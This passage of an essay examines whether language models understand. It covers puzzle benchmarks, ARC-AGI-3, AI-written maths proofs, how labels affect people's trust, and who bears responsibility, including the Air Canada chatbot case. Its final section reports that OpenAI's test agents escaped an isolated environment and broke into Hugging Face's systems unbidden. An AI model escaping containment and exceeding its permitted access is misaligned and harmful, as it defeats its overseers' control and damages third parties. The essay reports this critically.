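Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models have a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept or no consistent idea at all. They asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate query whether the result was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so only about 2% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 still failed 52% of the editing tasks, so inconsistency can't fully explain the failures.

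Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. But they looked only at outputs, and a model could have one good representation that it uses for some tasks and not others. Claude seems to use its representation of "Spanish" this way.

The paper's biggest weakness is that its tests weren't given to people. It argues from examples that a person who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes, but teachers often meet students who can recite a definition and not apply it. The paper partly answers this by requiring models to classify several examples correctly as well as give the definition. This improved the models' later answers only modestly. GPT-4o's bad poem is also less strange given that it had to produce the poem one token at a time and couldn't revise it. A person improvising a poem aloud might also miss a rhyme and notice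 immediately.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the failure rates may be very different for current ones.

### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* caused a bigger argument. Shojaee and colleagues, who work at Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. You have to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, you move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore slightly more than doubles the work:

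minimum moves = 2ⁿ − 1

That is 31 moves for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy also fell to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks. Near that point, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Including the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

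Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted mostly by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. His best point concerned a puzzle in which actors and their agents must cross a river. Under the rules, six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for not solving cases that have no solution. They dropped those cases from the revised paper but pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

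Lawsen also argued that the models could solve the Tower of Hanoi but didn't write out the whole answer. One wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". When he asked for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, the models nearly always wrote a correct one, although he admits he ran too few trials to be sure.

The output limit does not explain all the failures. By Lawsen's own estimate, the models had room to list the moves for about 12 disks. Shojaee and colleagues also found that with eight disks, the first illegal move came after about 40 of the 255 moves, so the models were making mistakes, not just stopping early. The program is also weak evidence, because it is a standard programming exercise that a model could have memorized.

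A better defence is that small slips add up. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 raised to the number of moves, which is 28% for seven disks, 8% for eight and 0.003% for ten. The success rate collapses even though the model is equally reliable on each move. Shojaee and colleagues reply that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token. This rules out unlucky sampling but not mistakes in the model's calculations. Their better evidence is that Claude made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, which a constant rate of slips doesn't easily explain.

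Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time so that it didn't need to give long answers. It still began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi with around eight disks. On solvable river-crossing puzzles, it got as many as 100 pairs across with a boat for four, which is easy because one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others over. It had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, which has no such easy method.

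Both sides were partly right. The failures were real, but they are poor evidence that the models didn't understand the puzzles, because a person who fully understood the Tower of Hanoi could also lose her place in a list of 255 moves. The river result is stronger evidence against understanding, because an 11-move solution leaves little room for slips to build up. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of the larger river puzzles. If so, this is another case, like the ciphers, of models finding rare tasks harder than common ones.

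### What newer models get wrong

In July 2026, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) reported an experiment that is harder to pass from memory. It described an invented world where force equals mass times velocity:

F = mv

In our world, force equals mass times acceleration, so an object under a steady force keeps speeding up. In the invented world, such an object would move at a steady speed and stop as soon as the force stopped, roughly as Aristotle thought. The models had to work out the rule from observations, state it and organize its consequences.

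The models passed only 6 of 15 trials. Gemini went back to the real formula, F = ma, in four of its five trials, as we would expect if a very common formula outweighed the evidence the model was given. GPT-5.5 found the right rules every time but failed three trials because its rules were repetitive and badly organized, which seems more like a fault of presentation than a failure to understand.

Vision is another weak point. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave models 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 got 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%, even at their highest effort settings. But a person with very poor eyesight would also fail, and we wouldn't conclude that she couldn't count. Researchers could describe the same loops in words to test whether these models have trouble seeing or understanding.

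### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, designed the games to be unfamiliar, so memorized answers should be of little use. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level depends on how many actions the model needs compared with a human player:

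score = (human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores only 1%. In March 2026 no leading model reached 1% overall.

By July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. OpenAI then found that Sol's low score was partly due to the software connecting it to the games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and eventually dropped the oldest moves as well, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The weights hadn't changed, so the lower score had understated what the model could do.

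ARC Prize now reports results for two set-ups. In the Standard one, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and summarizes long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives these scores:

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
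|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The 99.9% got most of the attention, often alongside Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures come from different set-ups. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

Astra's behaviour is more informative than its score. It kept notes in its own shorthand, such as "retract10 to2", to track the state of a game and plan its moves. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened next. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. Neither a lookup table nor a player with no idea what its actions would change could do this in a game it had never seen. Astra therefore comes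 close to passing Woodward's test, at least for these small worlds.

Contamination is still possible in a weaker form, because companies have known the format of the games since March and could have trained their models on similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than the model before it. This evidence is only about Opus 5, but the same check would be worth running on Astra. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra has general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks.

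### New mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level maths problems from Epoch AI. Early models solved only a few, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that Astra scored 98%.

A final answer can be right for the wrong reason, but this is much less likely with a complete proof, because every step has to follow from the ones before it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The Riemann hypothesis implies that a certain function has no zeros where the real part of its input is above 1/2, and one manuscript contains a claimed proof that there are none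 above 7/8. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that this would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal".

Mathematicians haven't yet confirmed most of these results. Many of the proofs have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. But Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports, citing an OpenAI representative, that about half the results came out without full verification. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release haven't endorsed the findings. A Lean check also doesn't establish whether a result matters, or whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim.

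If most of the proofs hold up, it seems unlikely that the model copied them, since they solve hundreds of open problems, although the Erdős episode is a reason to check. Two mathematicians have also alleged that OpenAI used their data and ideas in an earlier result, its September work on the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI denies. The model could have found some proofs by trying many approaches and discarding the failures, but people do that too. There are far too many possible proofs for anyone to find a long one by blind search, so something in the model must be good at telling promising steps from useless ones.

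Some mathematicians doubt that the manuscripts help anyone else understand the problems. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior colleague of the writer's found one so unintelligible that he would have rejected it immediately as a journal editor. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports similar worries about whether other people can follow the reasoning and build on it. These complaints are about whether readers understand the proofs, and they don't settle whether the model does. We normally expect someone who understands a proof to be able to explain it, but plenty of good mathematicians write badly. Mathematicians could test the model by asking it which assumptions can be dropped and where the proof would fail without the others.

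### Would people pass the same tests?

People often do worse on tests than comparisons with machines suggest. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of its games, but this doesn't mean that an average person would score 100%. OpenAI estimates from records of human play that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Only three people took the loop-counting test, and nobody measured how often people who can define the sunk cost fallacy fail to spot an example of it.

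Still, people's abilities tend to go together in ways that models' abilities don't. We would be astonished to meet someone who could prove new theorems but couldn't count a few loops of string in front of her. Imperfect performance doesn't show a complete lack of understanding, since everyone performs imperfectly. The more interesting possibilities are that models understand partially or in an unusual way.

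Partial understanding fits some of the evidence well. A model that can define slant rhyme but not produce one understands less about it than a poet does. According to the keystone argument, a model may also go wrong where no person with the same successes would. That difference in mistakes doesn't by itself show that the model has a different kind of understanding. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed very bad at new games partly because its software kept deleting its reasoning, which would make a person's mistakes look strange too.

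### How the answer depends on the account

On an ability-based account, Astra understands the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games about as well as a typical successful player, because it can use them as efficiently. Failures count just as directly against understanding, but only of the thing tested, so trouble with tangled loops is no reason to doubt that a model understands algebra. Supporters of this account would also have to say whether occasional mistakes count. The models in Apple's study didn't understand the Tower of Hanoi if that means being able to produce 255 correct moves, but they may have if it means being able to choose the right move from most positions.

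If understanding means having an internal model of the subject, these scores are only indirect evidence of it. Good results are stronger evidence when no shallow method could have produced them, so a correct new proof counts for more than a correct definition, which the language model could have repeated from its training text. But good results can still mislead, since the taxi networks chose nearly perfect turns even though their internal map was incoherent.

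Astra's notes may not show its actual model of a game, because a language model's written reasoning needn't match the computation that produces its answers. Researchers could test this by changing a note between moves, for instance by recording a mechanism's length as 2 when it is 3, and checking whether Astra's next moves fit the false length. They can't yet run a similar test on the model behind the 722 manuscripts, because OpenAI hasn't released it. A mathematician with an ability-based view of understanding can start judging that model from its proofs now, while one with a model-based view would also want to know how it found them.

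## Does the description change how far people trust the output?

Most people who use a chatbot can't inspect its internal activity or check a long proof, so their trust in it may depend partly on how others describe it. Critics of words such as "understand" worry that this language makes people trust chatbots too much. Researchers have tested versions of this worry by describing the same system in different words, and the results don't support any simple rule.

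### "Artificial intelligence" or "statistical model"?

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to testing the statistical label. In the first experiment, 397 people each saw one of ten terms and rated whatever they took it to mean. On a five-point scale of general competence, "artificial intelligence" averaged 4.01 and "sophisticated statistical model" averaged 3.44. People were also less inclined to attribute beliefs, intentions and other human traits to the statistical model, which is roughly the effect Chiang hoped a different name would have.

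But the same people also compared the system with a human at 13 tasks, such as forecasting the weather and reading X-rays, and the term they saw made no significant difference to their answers. They tended to think a machine would be better than a human at forecasting the weather and worse at diagnosing mental illness.

In the second experiment, 622 people read about a worker called Chris. Some read that a system judged his performance from recordings of his calls with customers, and others that it chose which part of a factory's machinery he should check. They rated their trust in the decision from 1 to 7. These are some of the averages:

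| Who or what decides | Judging performance | Assigning work |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

For judging performance, people's average trust in a "statistical model" was more than a point higher than in "artificial intelligence". For assigning work, the statistical model had the lowest average trust of all. Langer and colleagues didn't separately test whether this was lower than the average for "artificial intelligence", but the effect of the statistical term differed significantly between the two tasks. The choice of term could also change a study's conclusion. For assigning work, people trusted "artificial intelligence" significantly less than a manager, but they didn't trust a "computer program" significantly less than a manager.

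The task affected trust more than the name did. Even "artificial intelligence" was trusted about two and a half points more when it only had to assign work. Nobody in these experiments used a system, and the stories weren't about chatbots. The trust ratings came from a single question. When the researchers used seven questions to measure how just the procedure seemed, the name made no significant difference.

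### Do human-like words make people trust a product more?

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga, Bender and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the way a product is described changes how much people trust it. The study used eight pairs of invented products, such as two self-driving vehicles, and each product had two short descriptions, one that used human-like language and one that avoided it. For example, an assistant called Cameron was "powered by artificial intelligence" in one version and "powered by automatic pattern matching" in the other. The 954 participants saw one product from each pair described in human-like language and the other in plainer language, and chose the one they would trust more.

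People picked the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 choices, or 51%, which isn't significantly more than the 50% expected if the wording made no difference. The share was also 51% when the question was which product would give its users better results.

Some products were exceptions. For instance, people somewhat preferred human-like descriptions of personal assistants in both rounds of the study. With so many comparisons, a few would look significant by chance, so this result needs a further test.

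The overall result counts against the simplest version of Bender's warning, that human-like words make people trust a product more. But a choice between two short advertisements doesn't rule out a slower effect on someone who talks to a chatbot every day for a year. Participants also had to pick a product even if they distrusted both.

Some participants' comments suggest that plainer words can make people think a program isn't AI. One person who read that Cameron used "automatic pattern matching" would trust it with data "more than any AI". Another preferred a legal program because it "doesn't use neural networks", although the description had only replaced "neural networks" with "weighted networks". A few comments can't show how common this is, but someone who distrusts AI might similarly trust a chatbot more on hearing that it is only "applied statistics".

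### From what people say to what they do

A short explanation of language models may influence people more than a new name for them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed three groups of American adults a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, depending on the group. A fourth group saw no video. All 470 participants then rated the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things and having intentions.

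The companion group's video made people see more of a mind in language models. Their ratings averaged 2.76 on a seven-point scale, against 2.40 for everyone else. Yet they trusted the models' output less than the tool group did, at 4.31 against 4.77.

Of the three videos, the machine video came closest to a statistical description because it explained how a model generates text. Its most useful effect appeared in a second experiment, nine months later, in which 604 people answered eight hard factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. Some of Theta's answers contained contradictions, such as the claims that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that the authorities have banned diving there. People who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on contradictory answers.

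This is the best evidence here that a description can help, because it changed what people did and made them more careful about answers with a visible fault. But the researchers had arranged for Theta's contradictory answers to be right as often as its consistent ones, so this caution wouldn't have improved anyone's score. Outside the experiment, a contradiction is probably a better sign of error, but a consistent false answer lacks that sign, however much the reader knows about how the model works.

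Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 American adults what they already believed about ChatGPT's mind and tested how readily they took its advice. The study did not vary how ChatGPT was described. Participants answered questions such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people, then saw an answer attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants were on their own.

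People who gave ChatGPT high ratings for abilities such as reasoning and memory took its advice more often. People who credited it with feelings took its advice slightly less often, and there was strong evidence that those who believed it was conscious did not follow its advice more. These are correlations, so they don't show that the beliefs caused the behaviour. Good results from ChatGPT might lead someone both to think it intelligent and to follow its advice.

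People who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they didn't follow its advice more. This difference between what people said and did is a reason for caution about the experiments on Chris and Cameron, which measured only what people said. People also weren't noticeably more willing to take ChatGPT's advice when it was more accurate.

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 2,000 conversations and found that people trusted a model more if it seemed competent, which fits the finding about reasoning and memory. They also trusted it more if it seemed warm and good at working out how others feel. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that people who credited ChatGPT with feelings followed its advice less, because a chatbot can seem warm without anyone believing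 that it feels anything. Kadambi and colleagues also measured people's impressions, which differed from their behaviour in the ChatGPT study.

All these effects may be modest because a chatbot's words influence people more than its label does. *The Embodied Hijack* describes a systematic review of research on artificial agents, which found that people keep attributing beliefs and intentions to systems even while saying the systems have none. They do so most when a system uses language and responds to what they write. So relabeling a chatbot that says "I'm so sorry to hear that" may have less effect than changing what it says.

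### What should trust rest on?

People rightly trust thermometers, which understand nothing about heat, while a doctor who understands fevers well can still misjudge one by feeling a child's forehead. So why should anyone care whether a chatbot understands, as long as its answers are reliable?

The case for relying on tests alone is strong. If you want to know whether to believe an answer, what matters is how often the system is right about questions like yours. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for a system that makes no mistakes on n test questions, drawn at random from some kind of question. You can be about 95% confident that, for questions of that kind:

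error rate < 3/n

If a system answers 300 questions without a mistake, its error rate is probably below 1%. You don't need to know how it works to make this estimate, just as Breiman didn't need a theory of chemical fragments to trust his chlorine detector. But the estimate applies only to the kind of question the testers sampled.

Doctors often test for diabetes by measuring HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin in the blood that has sugar attached to it. Sugar collects on haemoglobin throughout the life of a red blood cell, normally about four months, so the result reflects a person's average blood sugar over that time. A result of 6.5% or more usually means diabetes.

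A hypothetical chatbot correctly answers 995 of 1,000 test questions about HbA1c results. A woman tells it that her result is 5.4% and that she has haemolytic anaemia, a condition that destroys red blood cells early. Her cells have had less time to collect sugar, so her result could look normal even if she has diabetes. If the five questions the chatbot got wrong were the only ones about patients like her, its 99.5% score would be accurate overall but misleading for her. If the test included no such patients, the score would give her no direct evidence of whether the chatbot handles cases like hers correctly.

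Someone who understands why the test works could spot the problem without having seen a case like it. She could also answer the kind of what-if question Woodward recommends, such as what would happen if the cells lived longer than usual (the result would be too high). The main reason to want understanding as well as a good record is that understanding can guide a person or a machine in situations the record doesn't cover.

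A defender of testing could fairly reply that the developers should have included more patients with unusual blood cells, but nobody can list every exception in advance. Testers could instead keep inventing new exceptions and check whether the chatbot handles them correctly. Good results would be a track record of success in unfamiliar situations, which is also what we would expect from a system that understood. The two sides would then recommend much the same tests, though they would still disagree about whether passing shows anything more than reliability.

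A good record on familiar questions can mislead. Keller and Eisenmann describe a psychological test in which someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that actually contains popcorn. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that she would expect chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, the model still answered that she would expect chocolate. Later researchers found that models avoided many such errors if the prompt explained that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but anyone who had judged it by the standard test would have expected it to pass the transparent version too.

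The thermometer example also supports testing alone less than it first appears to. We know how a mercury thermometer works, so we can predict without testing that it will fail below about −39 °C, where mercury freezes. Because we understand the thermometer, it doesn't need to understand anything itself. Even a language model's developers can rarely explain why it gave a particular answer, so they can't predict most of its failures this way. The statistical description helps a little, as it did when McCoy and colleagues predicted trouble with rare ciphers, but the woman with anaemia can't use it to decide whether to believe her chatbot. She needs either the chatbot or somebody who checks its answer to understand the blood test.

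### Is it all bullshit?

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that chatbots produce bullshit. They were using the word in Harry Frankfurt's sense. According to Frankfurt, a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Bullshit is speech produced without concern for the truth.
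2. A language model is built to produce text that seems human, and it has no concern for the truth.
3. So its output is bullshit, including the parts that are true.

They call this "soft" bullshit because it requires no intention to deceive. It is more difficult to show that a chatbot produces "hard" bullshit, which involves trying to mislead people about what you are up to.

They also reject the word "hallucination" for a chatbot's errors, and Bender agrees. In an interview, *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), she points out that a hallucination is a false perception and a language model doesn't perceive anything. She also thinks the word suggests a system that tries to be right and usually succeeds. In her view, the model only works out a likely next word, and if the result is true, "that's by chance".

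One objection is that a thermometer has no concern for the truth either, and nobody calls its readings bullshit. Hicks and his colleagues could answer that people designed thermometers to track temperature and language models to produce plausible text. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on the designers' aims. Developers now also train models on checked answers, and in that training they aim for correct answers.

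"By chance" is too strong even for ordinary facts. A model that always names the right capital of the Netherlands isn't doing so by chance, because people usually get it right in the text the model learned from. The phrase fits much better when a chatbot invents somebody's birthday. Kalai and colleagues found that most tests reward a guess over "I don't know", and developers who train models to do well on such tests may be teaching them to present guesses as facts.

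Even a speaker with no concern for the truth can be worth listening to. A salesman might read out a safety leaflet without caring whether it is true, and you could still rely on what he read if engineers had checked the text. You would have good reason to stop relying on him once he put the leaflet down and began to improvise. It is much harder to tell when a chatbot has gone from repeating reliable text to improvising, especially if its stated confidence is poorly calibrated.

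### Trusting too much and too little

Suppose you can answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly on your own, whether the topic is common or obscure. A chatbot can answer 90 on the common topic but only 40 on the obscure one. If you accept everything it writes because you're told it "understands", you gain 30 correct answers on the common topic and lose 20 on the obscure one. If you ignore it because you're told it's "only statistics", you still get 60 on each. You would do best to use the chatbot only for the common topic, but neither description helps you tell which topics it is reliable on.

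The woman with anaemia could be harmed by too much trust in the chatbot or too little. It might assure her, in clear, confident prose, that 5.4% is a normal result. If she believes it understands diabetes, she has less reason to ask whether it took her anaemia into account. *The Embodied Hijack* cites reports that users treat fluent writing as a sign of understanding even when a model's performance on unfamiliar tasks suggests otherwise. If the chatbot instead correctly warns her that anaemia can distort the test, her doctor might dismiss the warning as mere pattern matching and miss her diabetes.

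People can underrate a whole technology in the same way. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was learning the rules of unfamiliar games, but every leading model had done badly at the ARC-AGI-3 games in March, and people could easily have concluded then that a word predictor can't learn such rules. "Only statistics" described how developers build these models equally well in both months, so it was no guide to what the models could do, which people have to know to decide what precautions to take.

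### Choosing better words

Some human-like words are easy to replace. "The chatbot gave a false birthday" is as clear as "the chatbot hallucinated a birthday", and doesn't imply that the chatbot perceived anything. Critics' metaphors can also mislead. One of Bender's interviewers suggested that "stochastic parrot" might lead people to think a program is aware of the world as a bird is. Bender had said earlier in the interview that the metaphor is better drawn from the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, than from the animal.

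Avoiding every such word would rule out some useful descriptions, though. Saying that a coding agent "thinks the file is missing" can help a programmer predict what it will do next. The same sentence is riskier in an advertisement, because readers may not know the limits of the comparison with human thinking.

Langer and colleagues suggest that the choice of term may matter less when people also learn how a system was developed and how accurate it proved. They haven't tested this, but it seems the most promising approach. The company behind the imaginary diabetes chatbot could describe its tests instead of claiming that the chatbot understands blood tests or that it is only statistics. It could write, "In our tests, it answered 995 of 1,000 questions about HbA1c results correctly. We did not test it on people with blood disorders." The woman with anaemia would then know to ask her doctor.

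## Who is responsible when the output does harm?

If someone acts on bad advice from a chatbot, we could blame the person who relied on the advice, the company that offered the chatbot, the developers who trained it, or the chatbot itself. How people divide the blame depends partly on how others describe the system. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested this with stories about a computer-generated picture.

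They took the idea from a real sale. In 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by a neural network, for $432,500, after estimating it at $10,000. The auction house said that the portrait "was created by an artificial intelligence". But an art collective called Obvious had selected the image, printed it and put it up for sale. Obvious had apparently adapted code that a nineteen-year-old, Robbie Barrat, had shared online, but the collective got all the money.

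The stories in the experiments had four human roles: an artist who trained the network, a curator who chose the picture and took it to auction, a technologist who wrote the learning algorithm, and a crowd of people whose work the network learned from. Some participants read that the AI was a tool the artist used, and others read that it was an artist acting for itself. The picture either sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law and led to a fine.

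When the story described the AI as an agent, participants held the AI and the technologist more responsible and the artist less. When they divided about $400,000 among the people, they assigned the artist a smaller share and the technologist a larger one, whether the money was a prize for a good outcome or a fine for a bad one. Under both descriptions, the artist still came first, followed by the curator, the technologist and the crowd.

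Critics had worried that human-like descriptions of AI would make everyone involved seem less responsible. This experiment suggests instead that they make some people seem less responsible and others more. In an earlier experiment, where everyone read the same description, people who saw the AI as more human-like gave it more responsibility (an average of 4.75, against 3.03) without giving any of the humans less.

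The main weakness is that the "agent" story differed in more than wording. The AI in it also did more by itself, so participants may have been responding sensibly to different events. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they studied only one way of making pictures. They cite a study by Gill of a more serious harm, in which people thought it more permissible for a self-driving car to harm a pedestrian than for a human driver to do so, apparently because they held the car responsible.

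### The responsibility gap

These experiments measure whom people blame, not whom they should blame. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible when a learning machine does harm.

If you burn your house down with a candle, it is your fault, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer. Matthias thinks we divide responsibility this way because it follows control. You know what a candle normally does and can decide how to use it, whereas only the manufacturer could have prevented an explosion. He then argues:

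1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it learns, and neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in every situation.
3. So nobody has enough control over some of the things it does.
4. So nobody can fairly be held responsible for those things.

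One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own settings since it was installed, so nobody could have predicted the delay.

Unlike the lift, a chatbot normally keeps the same weights between updates, so developers can test the exact system they release. But they can't test every question people will ask, and Matthias thought that even a network that had finished learning was a black box, because nobody could look at the information stored inside it. Probes and interventions now let researchers examine some of that information.

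### Answering for the decision to use it

A company that can't predict what its system will do still chooses whether to use it, what to use it for and what checks to add, and it can be held responsible for those choices.

Matthias partly accepts this. In a footnote, he says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning people of the dangers. But he considers this a separate point, and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose, because some jobs are too complicated for machines that don't learn.

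The manufacturer could have known that somebody would be stranded sooner or later, even if it couldn't have known that it would be this executive on this day. Matthias himself says that a system that learns by trial and error is bound to make errors. Without predicting anything, the manufacturer could have prevented the problem by adding a rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes.

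People can be answerable for a decision without deserving blame for it. Matthias describes a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, so it gives more false alarms. A clinic that uses it may be doing the right thing, even though the false alarms will frighten some healthy patients. The clinic still owes those patients an explanation and a second test.

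The reply also doesn't fully close the gap. If a system causes a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect, it may be unfair to blame anyone. Matthias compares this to a Mars rover that falls into a hole during a sandstorm, when the technician on Earth can barely see and her signals take 20 minutes to arrive. In such cases, society shares the cost through taxes or insurance.

None of this requires deciding whether the system understands anything. An employer may have to answer for a new employee, who understands the job, and for a faulty machine, which doesn't. Matthias also set aside the question of whether machines are really intelligent, because the responsibility gap concerns what people can control.

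Understanding matters when we ask whether the system itself deserves blame. But even if it did, the company would still share the blame. If a bank gives a new guard every key and never checks on him, and he robs it, the customers can reasonably blame both the guard and the bank.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer included a link to the airline's policy, under which passengers could not claim the reduction after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada refused.

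In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers decided the case for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and wrote, in his own words rather than the airline's, that it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

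The argument would be strange even if the chatbot were a person, because companies are ordinarily responsible for what their staff tell customers. Rivers reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He wrote that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

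Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. None of these requirements concerns how the chatbot produced its answer. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. Moffatt used it a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, so it may have been a language model or a set of hand-written replies, and the tribunal's reasoning applies equally to both.

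The case is a limited guide to what other companies will have to pay for. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision. An employee represented the airline, which relied on contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy. The legal question was whether the airline had taken reasonable care, so a better-prepared company might also show that it had tested its chatbot thoroughly.

Sookman (2024) describes the decision as a small step beyond earlier law, which dealt with automated tools that somebody had programmed in advance. With a language model, nobody wrote the wrong answer, so a company could try Matthias's argument and say it had no way to predict the error. That argument would be hard to make under Rivers's view that an airline is responsible for all the information on its website.

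In her interview on metaphors, Bender described AI-generated material as "synthetic media that nobody has accountability for". She is right that a chatbot can't take responsibility for its answers as an author can. But Moffatt's case shows that the company that published them can be held responsible.

### The Hugging Face incident

A much more serious case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents running on those models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this.

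In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had gone "to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". This wording makes them sound like overeager employees. OpenAI disclosed in the same statement that it had left off the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure what the models could do without them.

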